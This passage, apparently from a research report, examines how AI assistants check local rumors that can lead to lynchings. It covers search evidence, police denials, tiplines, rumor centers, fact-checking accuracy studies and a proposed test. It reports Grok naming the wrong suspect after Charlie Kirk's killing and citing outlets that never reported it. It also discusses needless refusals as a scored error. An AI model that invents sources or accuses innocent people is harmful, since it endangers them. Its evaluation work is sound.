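Here P(nothing | real) is the probability that a search finds nothing when the kidnapping did happen. The figures that follow are invented. Of 1,000 warnings like the one about the white van, 20%, or 200, would concern a real kidnapping.

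After an hour, a search finds nothing for 80% of the real kidnappings, because no one has written about them yet, and for 99% of the false alarms. That makes 160 empty searches for real kidnappings and 792 for false alarms. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the warning is real is therefore 160 ÷ 952, or about 17%, only slightly lower than the 20% the user started with.

By the next day, reporters have covered most of the real cases, and a search finds nothing for only 10% of them. Of the 812 searches that find nothing, 20 are about real kidnappings, or about 2.5%. "I found no reports of this" is weak evidence against the claim at ten in the morning but quite strong evidence a day later, so an assistant that says it should also mention how old the claim is.

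The second figure depends on somebody covering the story. In a district without a newspaper, a search might still find nothing for 60% of real kidnappings after a day, and the chance would then fall only to about 13%. Repeating the search doesn't help much either, because every query searches the same news coverage, and whatever keeps the story out of one result will probably keep it out of the others. An assistant that used all five web queries that Private Processing allows, and treated each empty result as independent evidence, would lower its estimate too far, from 20% to about 8% within the first hour.

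Finding a news report can also mislead. In the first hour, 40 of the 200 real cases and 8 of the 800 false ones produce a report, so a warning with a report has an 83% chance of being real. Now suppose that local news sites copy alarming forwards without checking them, so that 80 of the false warnings produce a report. The chance drops to 33%. Some newspapers made a similar mistake at Baruipur. An assistant needs to check where a report got its information, because three websites quoting the same forward count as one source.

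The starting figure matters most in the first hour, and nobody knows it for kidnapping warnings. It probably varies a good deal between places. The New York Times' *How False Antifa Protest Rumors Spread* found that in 2020, rumors that antifa, a loose collective of anti-fascist activists, was on its way alarmed residents of at least 41 American cities and towns. The threat never appeared in any of them. A newspaper looking into false rumors will collect false ones, but a checker who saw the same story in another town could reasonably start far below 20%. In Indonesia in early 2023, where the government had recorded several real kidnappings, a checker would have had to start higher.

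These figures also cover only whether a child was taken, not who did it. If there is a 17% chance that someone took a child, and a 50% chance that a forwarded photograph shows the right people when someone did, then the chance that the two men beside the van are guilty is about 8%, and even that is a generous estimate.

### What a police denial proves

At the start of October 2026, a voice recording and a short video spread on WhatsApp and Instagram in Pune, a large city in western India. In the story, a woman on a scooter refused to help another woman, who kicked the scooter and left. When the rider went to a police station, officers supposedly told her that 123 girls had been kidnapped in similar incidents in the past 22 hours, or about one every eleven minutes.

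The police denied the claim. *Pune Police Debunk Viral Claim Of 123 Girls Kidnapped In 22 Hours* (Bhatkhande, 2026) reports that officers found and spoke to the woman who had made the recording, and also questioned residents, neighbors and representatives of the housing society concerned. Gauhar Hasan, the deputy commissioner in charge of crime, called the claim "completely fake" in a video message to residents.

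As with the empty search, the weight of a police denial depends on how likely it would be if the claim were true. If 123 girls had vanished in a day, 123 families would be at police stations, and no force could overlook them or hide them for long. The denial is therefore close to conclusive about the number. It is much weaker evidence against anything smaller. The checks that Bhatkhande describes concern the 123 kidnappings, so they can't rule out that someone kicked a scooter or that one girl went missing in Pune that week.

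Bhatkhande offers an explanation for the figure. In May 2026 India's Supreme Court told the police to register a first information report, the document that opens a criminal case, as soon as anyone goes missing, and to include the legal provisions on kidnapping, abduction or trafficking. In August it clarified that this applied to people of every age. A teenager who gets home late after missing a bus can therefore appear in official records as a kidnapping case. This explanation for the confusion is plausible but unproven. A count of the missing-person cases that Pune's police opened in those 22 hours would test it directly.

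The court's order creates a problem for anyone who checks such claims in India. An assistant that finds a kidnapping case on record for the day in question may report that the police have confirmed the event, when they have confirmed only that someone was missing. In the white-van case, the police could have opened a kidnapping case by lunchtime while the girl was at her aunt's house.

A denial also covers only what the police looked into. If the white-van warning reached a user in Pune two days later, a search would probably turn up Hasan's statement, but it would be wrong to reply that police had dismissed the kidnapping rumors, because Hasan had dismissed only one. If a single child had been taken that morning, the police might have nothing on record because the family was still searching the neighborhood.

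Sometimes the police know of a case and have not acted, as the girl's relatives at Baruipur allege. If the relatives are right, any reassurance officers gave that night would have been given without a search.

Officials may also mislead people on purpose. Webb reports that after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, New York's mayor, John Lindsay, covered up real violence on the Friday night by spreading the word that the city was quiet. Webb writes that many observers thought this had probably prevented arson and looting over the following days, and he suggests that fighting rumor with rumor may be the best technique city officials have. The same guide quotes the supervisor of Chicago's rumor service, who insisted on "the bald truth, good or bad". Lindsay's method may have worked once, but people who find out about it have good reason to doubt the next denial, even if it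 is true.

An assistant should pass on a denial along with who made it, when, and what they checked. "Police traced the woman who made the recording and questioned her neighbors" gives a doubtful reader more to weigh than "Police say it is fake." Where people distrust the police, a source outside the force is more useful than a second police statement. If the rumor is about a missing child, that source could be the family or the school.

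### Tiplines and the three-day wait

An assistant has no reporters, so it depends on other people to establish local facts. In India, fact-checkers do some of this work through tiplines. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) examines one that ran on WhatsApp during the 2019 general election and received about 88,000 text messages and 34,655 different images.

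The researchers compared the tipline submissions with what was circulating in large public WhatsApp groups. Of the images shared at least 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, compared with 23% of text messages shared that often. Among the most widely shared tenth of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups. They estimate that 38.9% of image shares in the public groups came after someone had sent the image to the tipline. A system that instantly checked and blocked each image could have stopped those shares, but no such system existed.

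The white-van warning, by contrast, might pass through thirty family and village groups in one district and never come near 100 shares in a public group devoted to politics. Tiplines do receive some material like this, since only a quarter of the image clusters sent to the 2019 tipline matched anything in the public groups. But fact-checkers have limited time and put widespread claims first. They also have good reason to leave obscure ones alone, because publishing a fact-check can bring a rumor to people who had never heard it.

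Speed is the bigger obstacle. In the 2021 data that Shahi and Hale analysed, covering 580 text claims from 451 users, fact-checkers took 2.92 days on average to publish an answer to a new claim. (The averages for each language imply about 2.6 days.) English claims took 2.15 days and Telugu claims 3.2, although tens of millions of people speak Telugu. About 94% of claims had an answer within four days, but at Rainpada perhaps half an hour passed between the accusation and the first blows.

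In about 66% of the cases, the fact-checkers reached no verdict, recording that the message was out of scope, that the evidence was inconclusive or that they needed more information. Much of this was spam or chat, but some of the messages seem to be about the kind of local trouble that matters here. One user wrote about a hospital's negligence, and the fact-checkers marked the message inconclusive. Another wrote, in Hindi, "Somebody please talk to me, the matter is serious", and they marked it out of scope. Although a national organisation in Delhi can find out whether a photograph comes from Syria, it has few ways to find out what happened at a hospital in a town it has never visited.

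Tiplines do much better on repeated claims, because software can return the existing fact-check at once. Kazemi and colleagues define this step, called *claim matching*, as finding pairs of messages that a single fact-check could serve. Their model turns each message into a long list of numbers, and software compares the lists. A close match suggests a similar meaning. The model is trained to give a Bengali sentence nearly the same numbers as its English translation, so a fact-check in one language can match a forwarded message in another.

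A fact-check of one message may not fully cover another with a similar meaning. The human readers in that study rated pairs of messages on a four-point scale. A single fact-check could serve both messages in a "very similar" pair, but only part of each in a "somewhat similar" one. The readers rated two forwards about soldiers enforcing a curfew in Mumbai "somewhat similar" because they differed on how long the curfew would last and whether it included the city of Pune. They rated two warnings about fake pictures, one of the prime minister and one of a cricketer, "very dissimilar" even though the wording was almost the same.

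A white-van warning from Nashik and one from Nagpur, two cities in Maharashtra, might differ by a single word. If they used the same photograph, a fact-check of the photograph in the Nashik message would also apply to the Nagpur one, but it could not establish whether a child had gone missing in Nagpur that morning. Matching the whole message could lead an assistant to apply the old verdict to the new event, an error it would avoid by matching each of the five parts separately. A good reply would give the old verdict on the photograph and treat the event as new and unconfirmed.

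The supply of human fact-checks may also be shrinking. In 2024, when India held a general election, The Information, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Meta was reducing its payments to news organisations that check claims on WhatsApp. Two of them said that fewer fact-checkers would monitor discussions about elections, and one said that the cuts could hurt other checking as well. Meta has since retreated from fact-checking in the United States, and 19 American lawmakers criticised it for this in August 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026). That dispute is about American voters and does not show what Meta now spends on tiplines in India. But an assistant that searches for fact-checks can find only those that have been written, and less funding could mean fewer of them.

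### Una Hakika: someone to send

Massacres between the Orma and Pokomo ethnic groups killed about 170 people in the Tana Delta, a rural area in eastern Kenya, between August 2012 and January 2013. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation that works to prevent mass atrocities, concluded that rumors had helped create the fear behind the killings. In October 2013 it launched a service called Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?"

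*Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015), the project's own report on its first two years, describes how the project worked. Anyone who heard a rumor could report it free of charge by text message or phone. Staff judged whether each rumor could lead to violence and dealt with the most dangerous first. They then asked whoever was likely to know, such as the police, a charity working in the area or some of the 200 local volunteers they had trained. They used more than one source where they could. They carried out 369 investigations in 24 months, about one every two days.

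The staff were careful about who received their findings. Suppose residents of village A reported that someone had attacked village B. The staff would send their findings to subscribers in A but not to those in nearby village C, who might never have heard the rumor and might remember only the part about an attack. An assistant that answers in a private chat also reaches only someone who has already heard the rumor. But if it answers in a group of 200 people, most of whom skipped the original message, it may be telling them about the white van for the first time.

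When a frightening rumor turned out to be true, the staff sometimes delayed the reply briefly to consult local leaders. They also added context, for instance that a reported battle between communities had been a fight between two people. In August 2015 people began to report that a fisherman had disappeared and had probably been murdered. The rumor took five days to travel from the village of Nduru across the delta, by road and by phone. By the fifth day searchers had found his body, and the authorities used Una Hakika to send accurate information and call for calm. A simple denial at any point would have been wrong, because the fisherman was dead.

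Some reports were attempts to use the service against someone. In June 2014, residents of Ngao cited some tire tracks as evidence that trucks had carried weapons to Kipao, a rival village. Boyd and colleagues describe this as a tactic for getting the security forces to watch a neighbor, but they advise against dismissing such reports because one of them might be true. The tactic is a reason not to treat a large number of requests about the same accusation as evidence for it.

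Boyd and colleagues report a marked decrease in fighting between the two groups, but they don't claim to have caused it, and they warn that their survey results do not establish causes. The killings had stopped before the service began, after the government sent in a large security force. The study did not compare the area with a similar one that lacked the service. In some villages the survey relied on volunteers from meetings called by chiefs. Boyd and colleagues say the final sample was larger because the project had become popular, which would tend to bring in its admirers. There were also reprisal attacks and murders around Hurara, in the south of the delta, in late summer 2015.

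There is better evidence that people used and trusted the service. About one in 15 adults with a mobile phone subscribed, and in the final survey residents trusted it more than any source except radio and television. When gunmen attacked a police station in July 2014, people told Una Hakika several hours before they told the authorities. Subscribers rated the impartiality of the service and its staff lowest, at 7.43 out of 10. Kode Komora, a Pokomo café manager, told DW's *Curbing conflict via SMS* that people no longer panicked as they once had, though he was one of the volunteers and so not a neutral witness. In 2024, *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, a review of work on misinformation by CHIC, which had funded the organisation, still called for the capacity to evaluate such projects properly.

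### The rumor-control centers of the 1960s

American cities had tried something similar by telephone. Chicago set up the first rumor-control center in 1967, and Seattle copied it the next year, according to KUOW's *Seattle officials feared these rumors would start race riots* (2018). CityLab cites a count of at least 97 cities with such centers. Residents called to ask whether a story was true, and the staff tried to find out.

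Webb describes in detail how Chicago did it. Operators sat in front of a map of the city on which staff marked fires, sniping and closed streets. A colleague checked with the police at least every 20 minutes, and field workers phoned in from the troubled areas. If a caller asked about a block the staff knew nothing about, they used a telephone directory arranged by address to call residents there at random and ask whether they could see any disturbance. For the white-van story, calling a tea stall at the bus stand is probably the best check. An assistant can't make that call in most apps, but it can ask whether the user knows anyone who works there and could phone them.

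The arrangement broke down when people needed it most. After King's assassination, thousands of calls swamped Chicago's two lines, and callers waited for hours until the city had opened ten. In *Det(riot)ers*, an undergraduate thesis based on the Detroit center's archives, Pimentel (2020) found 1,399 calls on 7 April 1968 and an average of 2.2 a day in 1969. A city cannot keep enough trained staff waiting for a day more than 600 times as busy as usual. An AI assistant could talk to 1,399 worried people at once, but it would not increase the number of people able to find out what was happening on a particular street.

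If the aim was to prevent riots, the centers also heard from the wrong people. According to CityLab, most callers were white suburbanites far from any trouble, while black residents relied on family, friends and neighbors. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine told CityLab that people who distrust the government don't call its rumor line, and neither do people in the middle of an incident, because they think they know what is going on. Pimentel's call logs fit this description. On quiet days, Detroit's callers mostly passed on vague racial fears, such as a story that militants planned to kill one white child a day. Webb had noticed the distrust at the time. He advised cities to keep rumor lines separate from police lines, and said some cities did better when an independent organisation ran the center.

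Two black civil rights activists, Celes King III and Luther Fuller, founded such a center in Los Angeles in 1968, independently of the city government. Their volunteers went to crime scenes and protests to see for themselves. King considered the center remarkably effective, though he was judging his own work. It closed in 1973 because, he said, black journalists and officials had begun to provide the missing information.

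There is little evidence that shows whether the centers prevented violence. A federal commission on the riots praised Chicago's center, but the city still had three days of rioting in April 1968 while the center was taking calls. CityLab concludes that the centers "weren't all that effective", basing this mostly on who used them. Terry Ann Knopf, who wrote a book about rumors and riots, told CityLab that rumors are a symptom of the causes of racial violence rather than a cause, and KUOW likewise criticizes Seattle's leaders for fighting rumors instead of racism. If they are right, even a perfect center could not have done much. Researchers could have compared how often riots broke out, or how long they lasted, in the nearly 100 cities with centers and the many without, but the surviving evidence is mostly the opinions of people who ran the centers or looked back on them. There are also Detroit's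 call logs, which record what frightened people asked but not what they did afterward.

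## How accurate AI checks are, and how to test them

AI assistants have left a much larger record than Detroit's telephone operators did. On X, anyone can tag its assistant, Grok, under a public post and ask whether the post is true. The question and answer stay public, so researchers can count the requests and compare Grok's verdicts with people's.

### A million and a half questions on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studies English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to a bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. The September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren (2026) cite in *Fact-check?*, counts 1,555,275 requests. The researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's about as often (57.9% of the time) as the fact-checkers' verdicts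 matched one another (59.3%). An earlier version, based on 100 posts, reported 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, and other papers still quote the 54.5% figure.

Neither percentage is an accuracy rate, because professionals who disagree about two posts in five can't all be right. Much of the disagreement may be a matter of degree. In the earlier version, Renault and colleagues compared Grok with Perplexity on posts that both had rated. The two gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and one rated a post true while the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. On the remaining third or so, their ratings differed more mildly. Still, anyone who wants to grade an assistant on local accusations should send somebody to find out what happened, because a panel of experts reading the same websites might not agree on an answer.

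Wack and Warren studied what people ask Grok to verify. They took a random 10% sample, 47,899 replies, of the replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", and kept the questions about original posts that were still online. An AI model classified Grok's answers by verdict. Two people reclassified 100 of them, and when a person and the model both labeled the verdict as clearly true or false, their labels matched at least 96% of the time. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true. Counting mixed verdicts and refusals, Grok rated 40% of posts true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and declined to judge 2%.

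An assistant that called every alarming message false would therefore often be wrong, at least on X. Designers who worry about mobs may still be tempted to build one, because it would look accurate when tested on fact-checkers' archives. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts in a large collection of professional fact-checks were "true", since fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect. A program that always answered "false" would score around 90% on a test made from those archives, if partly true claims counted as false.

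The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts. The researchers also gave a sample of 600 queries to Perplexity's model, whose verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones among those it could resolve. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead would put the true share at about 50%. This check is helpful but not independent, because two assistants that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

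Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave only a verdict. When a user asks about a rumor involving a neighbor, "reports confirm this" is close to useless, because the reports could be a police statement or a website that copied the forwarded message.

### Why X is a poor guide to a village chat

A public post that draws questions on X has usually drawn comment from journalists and others too, so a search can find material about it. A search may find nothing about an accusation that has appeared only in a village group.

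The subjects also differ. About 5% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample (1,608) concerned crime, law or safety, while about 30% concerned war and politics. Only 5% of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was genuine, whereas most submissions to the Indian tiplines that Shahi and Hale studied were not text claims.

Both studies also leave out most of Grok's users. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that most prompts were not in English. About 18% asked Grok to verify something. Some of these questions are jokes at the poster's expense, though someone who asks in private about a kidnapper at the bus stand is probably not joking. The model that Wack and Warren used classed 24% of their queries as rhetorical or as containing no question.

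Nobody has a comparable sample of questions from private chats, so the share of kidnapping warnings that are true is unknown. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studied messages that stir up fear of Muslims in India, but it used public WhatsApp groups devoted to politics and acknowledges that there is no way to know how representative those groups are.

### What better evidence does for a verdict

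DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims already rated by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Each model had to pick the label PolitiFact had given the claim, out of six ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, the simple average of a model's F1 scores for the six labels. The F1 score for a label combines how often the model was right when it used that label with how many of the claims PolitiFact had given that label it identified. A perfect score is 1.

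In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models that relied on built-in knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning at length added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very little. The researchers then built a database of PolitiFact article summaries and gave each model the most relevant ones with the claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best setup went from 0.27 to 0.90.

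The summaries came from the same archive as the claims, so the models could presumably often read PolitiFact's conclusion about the claim they were judging. The result is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement, but it is still useful to a designer. A database of fact-checks could cover an old picture like the one from Ghouta, but it would have nothing on the white van in the first hour, and Stanford warns that the models could do worse on breaking news.

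Assistants have become much better at answering questions about same-day news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions over fourteen days in February 2026, all about what the BBC had reported that day in six languages. Four answered more than 90% correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 95.6%. When the chatbots had to answer one day's questions without a list of options, the group's accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. People who ask about a forwarded warning don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is the better guide. Even that may overstate the chatbots' accuracy on rumors, because the BBC is a prominent outlet and every question had a published answer.

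More than 70% of the errors began with the search. Either it found nothing relevant, or it found a similar story with different details and the chatbot answered from that. In the white-van case, a chatbot making the second kind of error would find a real kidnapping in another town and tell the user that the message is true.

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in questions about American news to make each one assume something false. One question asked the chatbot to describe the six survivors of an avalanche, but the answer options included the article's description of the nine victims. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these. GPT-5 accepted the false assumption 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The researchers had another AI model write these deliberately misleading questions and tested each chatbot on only 100, all in English.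 The companies have since moved on to newer models. But frightened people ask questions of this sort without meaning to, when instead of "Is this true?" they ask "Which way did the kidnappers go?", which assumes that there are kidnappers.

### When an assistant names the wrong person

After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah in September 2025, CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the authorities had released his name. One rumor accused a man said to be a registered Democrat from Utah. A NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database describes users asking Grok whether this was true. Grok replied that the man had been identified as the shooter and cited CNN and The New York Times, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, but neither had reported it. The man was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, and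 thousands of posts called him the killer.

Users asked the assistant to verify a rumor, and its answer made the rumor look like a confirmed report, with named sources. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots and found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. A named source helps only if a user or a second program opens it and finds the claim there.

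Grok also made the opposite mistake about the same killing. CBS News counted a dozen Grok posts from the day after Kirk's death that described him as alive, and NDTV quotes one that called the real video of the shooting a "meme edit". Grok also named the wrong suspect. It later posted that this was an error, but by then other users were sharing the man's name and face. Google's automatic search summary wrongly described the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. That error was gone by the next morning, but a correction that slow would have been too late to help Indrajit Tanti.

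The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly misidentified the man who disarmed one of the gunmen in the December 2025 attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, which killed 15 people. A month later, people used Grok to "unmask" an American immigration agent who had shot a woman. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) explains that AI cannot do this. The software generates a plausible face behind the mask. The AI Incident Database lists private citizens falsely accused of crimes among those harmed, including people who shared a name that users had attached to the agent. If a user asked an AI assistant to sharpen a blurred photograph of two men by a van, the faces in the new picture would likewise not be theirs.

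None of these reports gives an error rate, because journalists collected bad answers without counting the good ones. Google told CBS News that the vast majority of its responses on the subject were accurate. But the cases show that widely used assistants have accused innocent people of murder within hours of a crime, while the police were still looking for the killer.

### Hindi, Swahili and Bengali

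All six chatbots in the study by Suzgun and colleagues did worst in Hindi. They answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. They understood the questions well enough, but their searches tended to return English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English sources gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots repeated the English figures. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

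Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more local stories, which are harder in every language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favor English pages. But a user in Rainpada could still get a wrong answer about a local rumor, because many of the Hindi failures concerned incidents in villages, and English Wikipedia will have no article about something like a van at a bus stand.

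Even without searching, a model can also do worse in another language. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured how reliably each model rated a true claim above a false one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every model scored highest in English. The smallest, a version of Meta's Llama, scored 0.86 in English and 0.52 in Arabic. A simple program that read this model's internal activity scored 0.87 on the Arabic claims, so the model contained the information needed to tell true claims from false ones, but its ratings didn't reflect it. The researchers closed 75% of the gap on average by shifting and rotating the numbers representing that activity to line up with the English ones.

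That fix would matter for an assistant small enough to run on a phone. It can't help with a rumor about a kidnapping yesterday, because no model has been trained on news that recent in any language. The study also did not include Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Swahili and nine other African languages. The models read a document and a claim and had to say whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or lacked the information to settle it. Most of the medium-sized open models were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve, and the better open models came close to 60%. One model's average rose from 34% to 77% when it was given three solved examples first. Designers can easily include such examples in an assistant's standing instructions. Some of the examples should have "not enough information" as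 the answer, because that is often the right reply to a new accusation.

None of these three studies covers Bengali. Older work covers more languages but is out of date. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested 61,500 claims in 30 languages and found many refusals and weaker results in the less common languages, but it used models as old as GPT-3.5. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) got its best results in both languages by retrieving evidence first. The effect of poor evidence is less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) notes that earlier research had not compared the effect of degraded evidence between widely and less widely supported languages. Its own tests cover eight European languages.

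### A test for local accusations

No published study appears to have tested AI assistants on the kind of rumor that precedes a lynching. Existing studies suggest how to build such a test, and a company could run it with a few dozen native speakers.

The testers begin with 100 invented accusations, such as the one about the white van. For each, they write three sets of web pages for the assistant to search. One set shows that the accusation is true, and another shows that it is false. The third contains nothing that could settle the accusation, which is either true or false but not yet knowable. Because the forwarded message is the same in all three, an assistant can't score well by treating capital letters and panic as signs of a lie. At least two people should label each of the five parts of the message separately, and the testers should rewrite any case on which the labelers disagree. The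 testers must also invent the names and check them against those of real residents, because accusing a real person could put them in danger.

Outside researchers can't control what WhatsApp's assistant finds on the web. They could ask it about real accusations as they appear, as Suzgun and colleagues did with the news, and have local reporters establish the facts afterward. This would take longer, and the true and false cases would not be matched, but it would test the search engine as well as the model.

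Next, the testers release the evidence in stages, starting a new conversation each time. The first stage has only the forwarded message. In the second, an hour later, the old car advertisement turns up, along with two local websites that have copied the warning. The assistant should now say that the photograph is old and that the rest is unconfirmed. It fails if it says that local media have confirmed the kidnapping. In the third stage, at noon, the police have registered a missing child, and the assistant should confirm that a child is missing but not that anyone took her. In the last stage, that evening, her family finds her at her aunt's house. The testers repeat every stage several times, because the same question can get different answers.

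Users also vary the question. The Quint describes an argument on X over a comparison of two Indian states. Grok and Perplexity both endorsed the original post, but Perplexity gave a different response when another user reworded the question. The test should include "is this true?", "who are these men?" and "which road are they on?"

The testers then check for prejudice by taking 200 false or unsettled accusations and writing each one twice, changing only the religion or origin of the accused, for example from "two Hindu men" to "two Muslim men". Suppose the assistant endorses only the Muslim version in 18 pairs and only the Hindu version in four. If the differences came only from random variation between runs, they would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 such tests. The change of religion therefore almost certainly made the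 difference. The cause could be the model or the pages it found, and the search queries, which WhatsApp shows to users, would help the testers tell which. The testers should compare refusals in the same way, in case the assistant gives a useful answer to someone accusing a Hindu but not to someone accusing a Muslim.

Finally, native speakers write the messages from scratch in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Swahili and Indonesian, because a literal translation from English would be too tidy. They include some voice notes and some Hindi in Latin letters, as people often type it. The questions should be sent from phones in the country concerned, to avoid the problem with American servers.

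### Keeping the errors apart

A single accuracy score would hide the errors that matter most, so the testers count three kinds separately. A *false denial* calls an accusation false when it is true or not yet knowable. A *false endorsement* calls it true, or treats it as true, when it is false or not yet knowable. A *needless refusal* withholds an answer that the evidence supports. This includes replying "unconfirmed" when the matter is settled, and declining to say anything when the assistant could at least have explained what is known so far. Here are invented results for two assistants:

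| Accusations | Assistant | Right | False denial | False endorsement | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true | A | 85 | 5 | – | 10 |
| 100 true | B | 60 | 5 | – | 35 |
| 100 false | A | 70 | – | 20 | 10 |
| 100 false | B | 60 | – | 5 | 35 |
| 100 not yet knowable | A | 40 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| 100 not yet knowable | B | 75 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| All 300 | A | 195 | 25 | 55 | 25 |
| All 300 | B | 195 | 15 | 10 | 80 |

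Both assistants are right 65% of the time, but A endorses 55 accusations that it shouldn't and B only ten. (A program that always said "false" would make no false endorsements at all. It would be right 100 times out of 300 and produce 200 false denials.)

To choose between A and B, a designer has to decide how bad each error is. Let *e* be the harm from a false endorsement, *d* from a false denial and *r* from a needless refusal. A's total harm minus B's is then

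(55*e* + 25*d* + 25*r*) − (10*e* + 15*d* + 80*r*) = 45*e* + 10*d* − 55*r*

If a false endorsement, a false denial and a needless refusal were equally harmful, the choice would not matter. B is better whenever the first two each do more harm than a needless refusal. That seems true of kidnapping rumors, where a false endorsement can help to get a stranger killed and a false denial can stop people looking for a missing child. Whether B is better also depends on what users do after an unsure answer, since some may believe the forwarded message anyway.

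The table uses equal thirds to make the test fair, but real requests will have a different mix. In the first hour, when a crowd may be forming, it is not yet possible to know whether most accusations are true. A endorses 35% of these accusations and B endorses 5%, a wider gap than for accusations already known to be false. If a company reports results separately for each kind of accusation, others can work out what to expect in their own district.

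A perfect score on a test of this size would prove little about rare errors. An assistant that endorsed 3% of false accusations would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need to try about 3,000 false accusations and find that the assistant endorsed none of them. The messages would all have to be different, because running the same 30 a hundred times would mostly show how the assistant handles those 30.

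## Saying that a rumor is false

A *correction* is a reply that says a claim is false and gives the reason. Even when the assistant's correction is right, the user may not believe it, or may believe it and forward the message anyway. Researchers have measured belief many times and willingness to share fairly often. They have much less evidence about what people do afterward, though that determines whether a stranger in a village gets hurt.

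### From belief to support for a mob

The experiment most directly relevant to the killings took place in people's homes in late 2022. Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024), in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, surveyed 1,800 Hindus in western Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and 1,500 people in Punjab, Pakistan. Each person listened on headphones to three short newscasts, each about a mob attack that followed a rumor. The researchers randomly chose whether each newscast went on to correct the rumor. In one of the Indian stories, the mob had heard that a Muslim man had abducted a Hindu woman to convert her. The correction said that reporters from several Hindi news channels had spent a month on the case, interviewed police, eyewitnesses and neighbors, and found that the couple had married for love.

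The corrections lowered people's support for the attackers, rated on a ten-point scale, by 8% to 10% in India and 17% to 19% in Pakistan. They also made people more willing to see the mob punished. Hearing that the police had arrested the attackers did not reduce support in either country.

An assistant could not honestly send a correction like that in the first hour, because nobody would have had a month to investigate. The newscast also came after the violence, and it replaced the rumor with another account of the same events. In the white van case, no other account exists until somebody finds the girl. The result is good evidence that people's support for a mob depends partly on whether they believe the rumor, but a hurried reply on a phone would probably have a smaller effect than the newscast did.

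Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, tested short messages about COVID-19 from Kubatana, a Zimbabwean civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers, soon after the government imposed a lockdown. In each of two weeks, Kubatana sent a message to a random half of its subscriber lists on Monday and to the rest on Saturday. It surveyed both groups on the Thursday in between, when only the first had received the message. The first group scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions, answering about seven percentage points more of them correctly.

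The researchers also estimated how many subscribers were breaking the lockdown, without asking anyone to admit it directly. Some subscribers got a list of four harmless activities, and others got the same list plus a fifth, visiting friends or family. They reported only how many of the activities they had done. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who had made a visit. That estimate was 37% among subscribers still waiting for the message and 7% among those who had received it.

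A single message is unlikely to have had so large an effect. Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered the survey, which left 868 responses. The method needs large samples, so the true drop could be far smaller. The subscribers had also chosen to hear from Kubatana. Only the second week's message corrected a falsehood, about fake cures, while the first explained how the virus spreads. Even so, this is one of the few experiments in which a WhatsApp message seems to have changed what people did.

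### A chatbot's correction, one week later

Neither experiment used an AI to deliver the correction. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a chatbot on out-of-context images, the same kind of fake as the photograph from Ghouta. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they showed people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. One caption presented a photograph from a Singapore news story about train fares as proof that the metro had reached India's cities.

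The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw no correction, one got links to sources and one read an explanation. The fourth talked to a chatbot that asked questions about the picture, the caption, the source and the evidence. The chatbot gave its verdict only after all five steps of the conversation.

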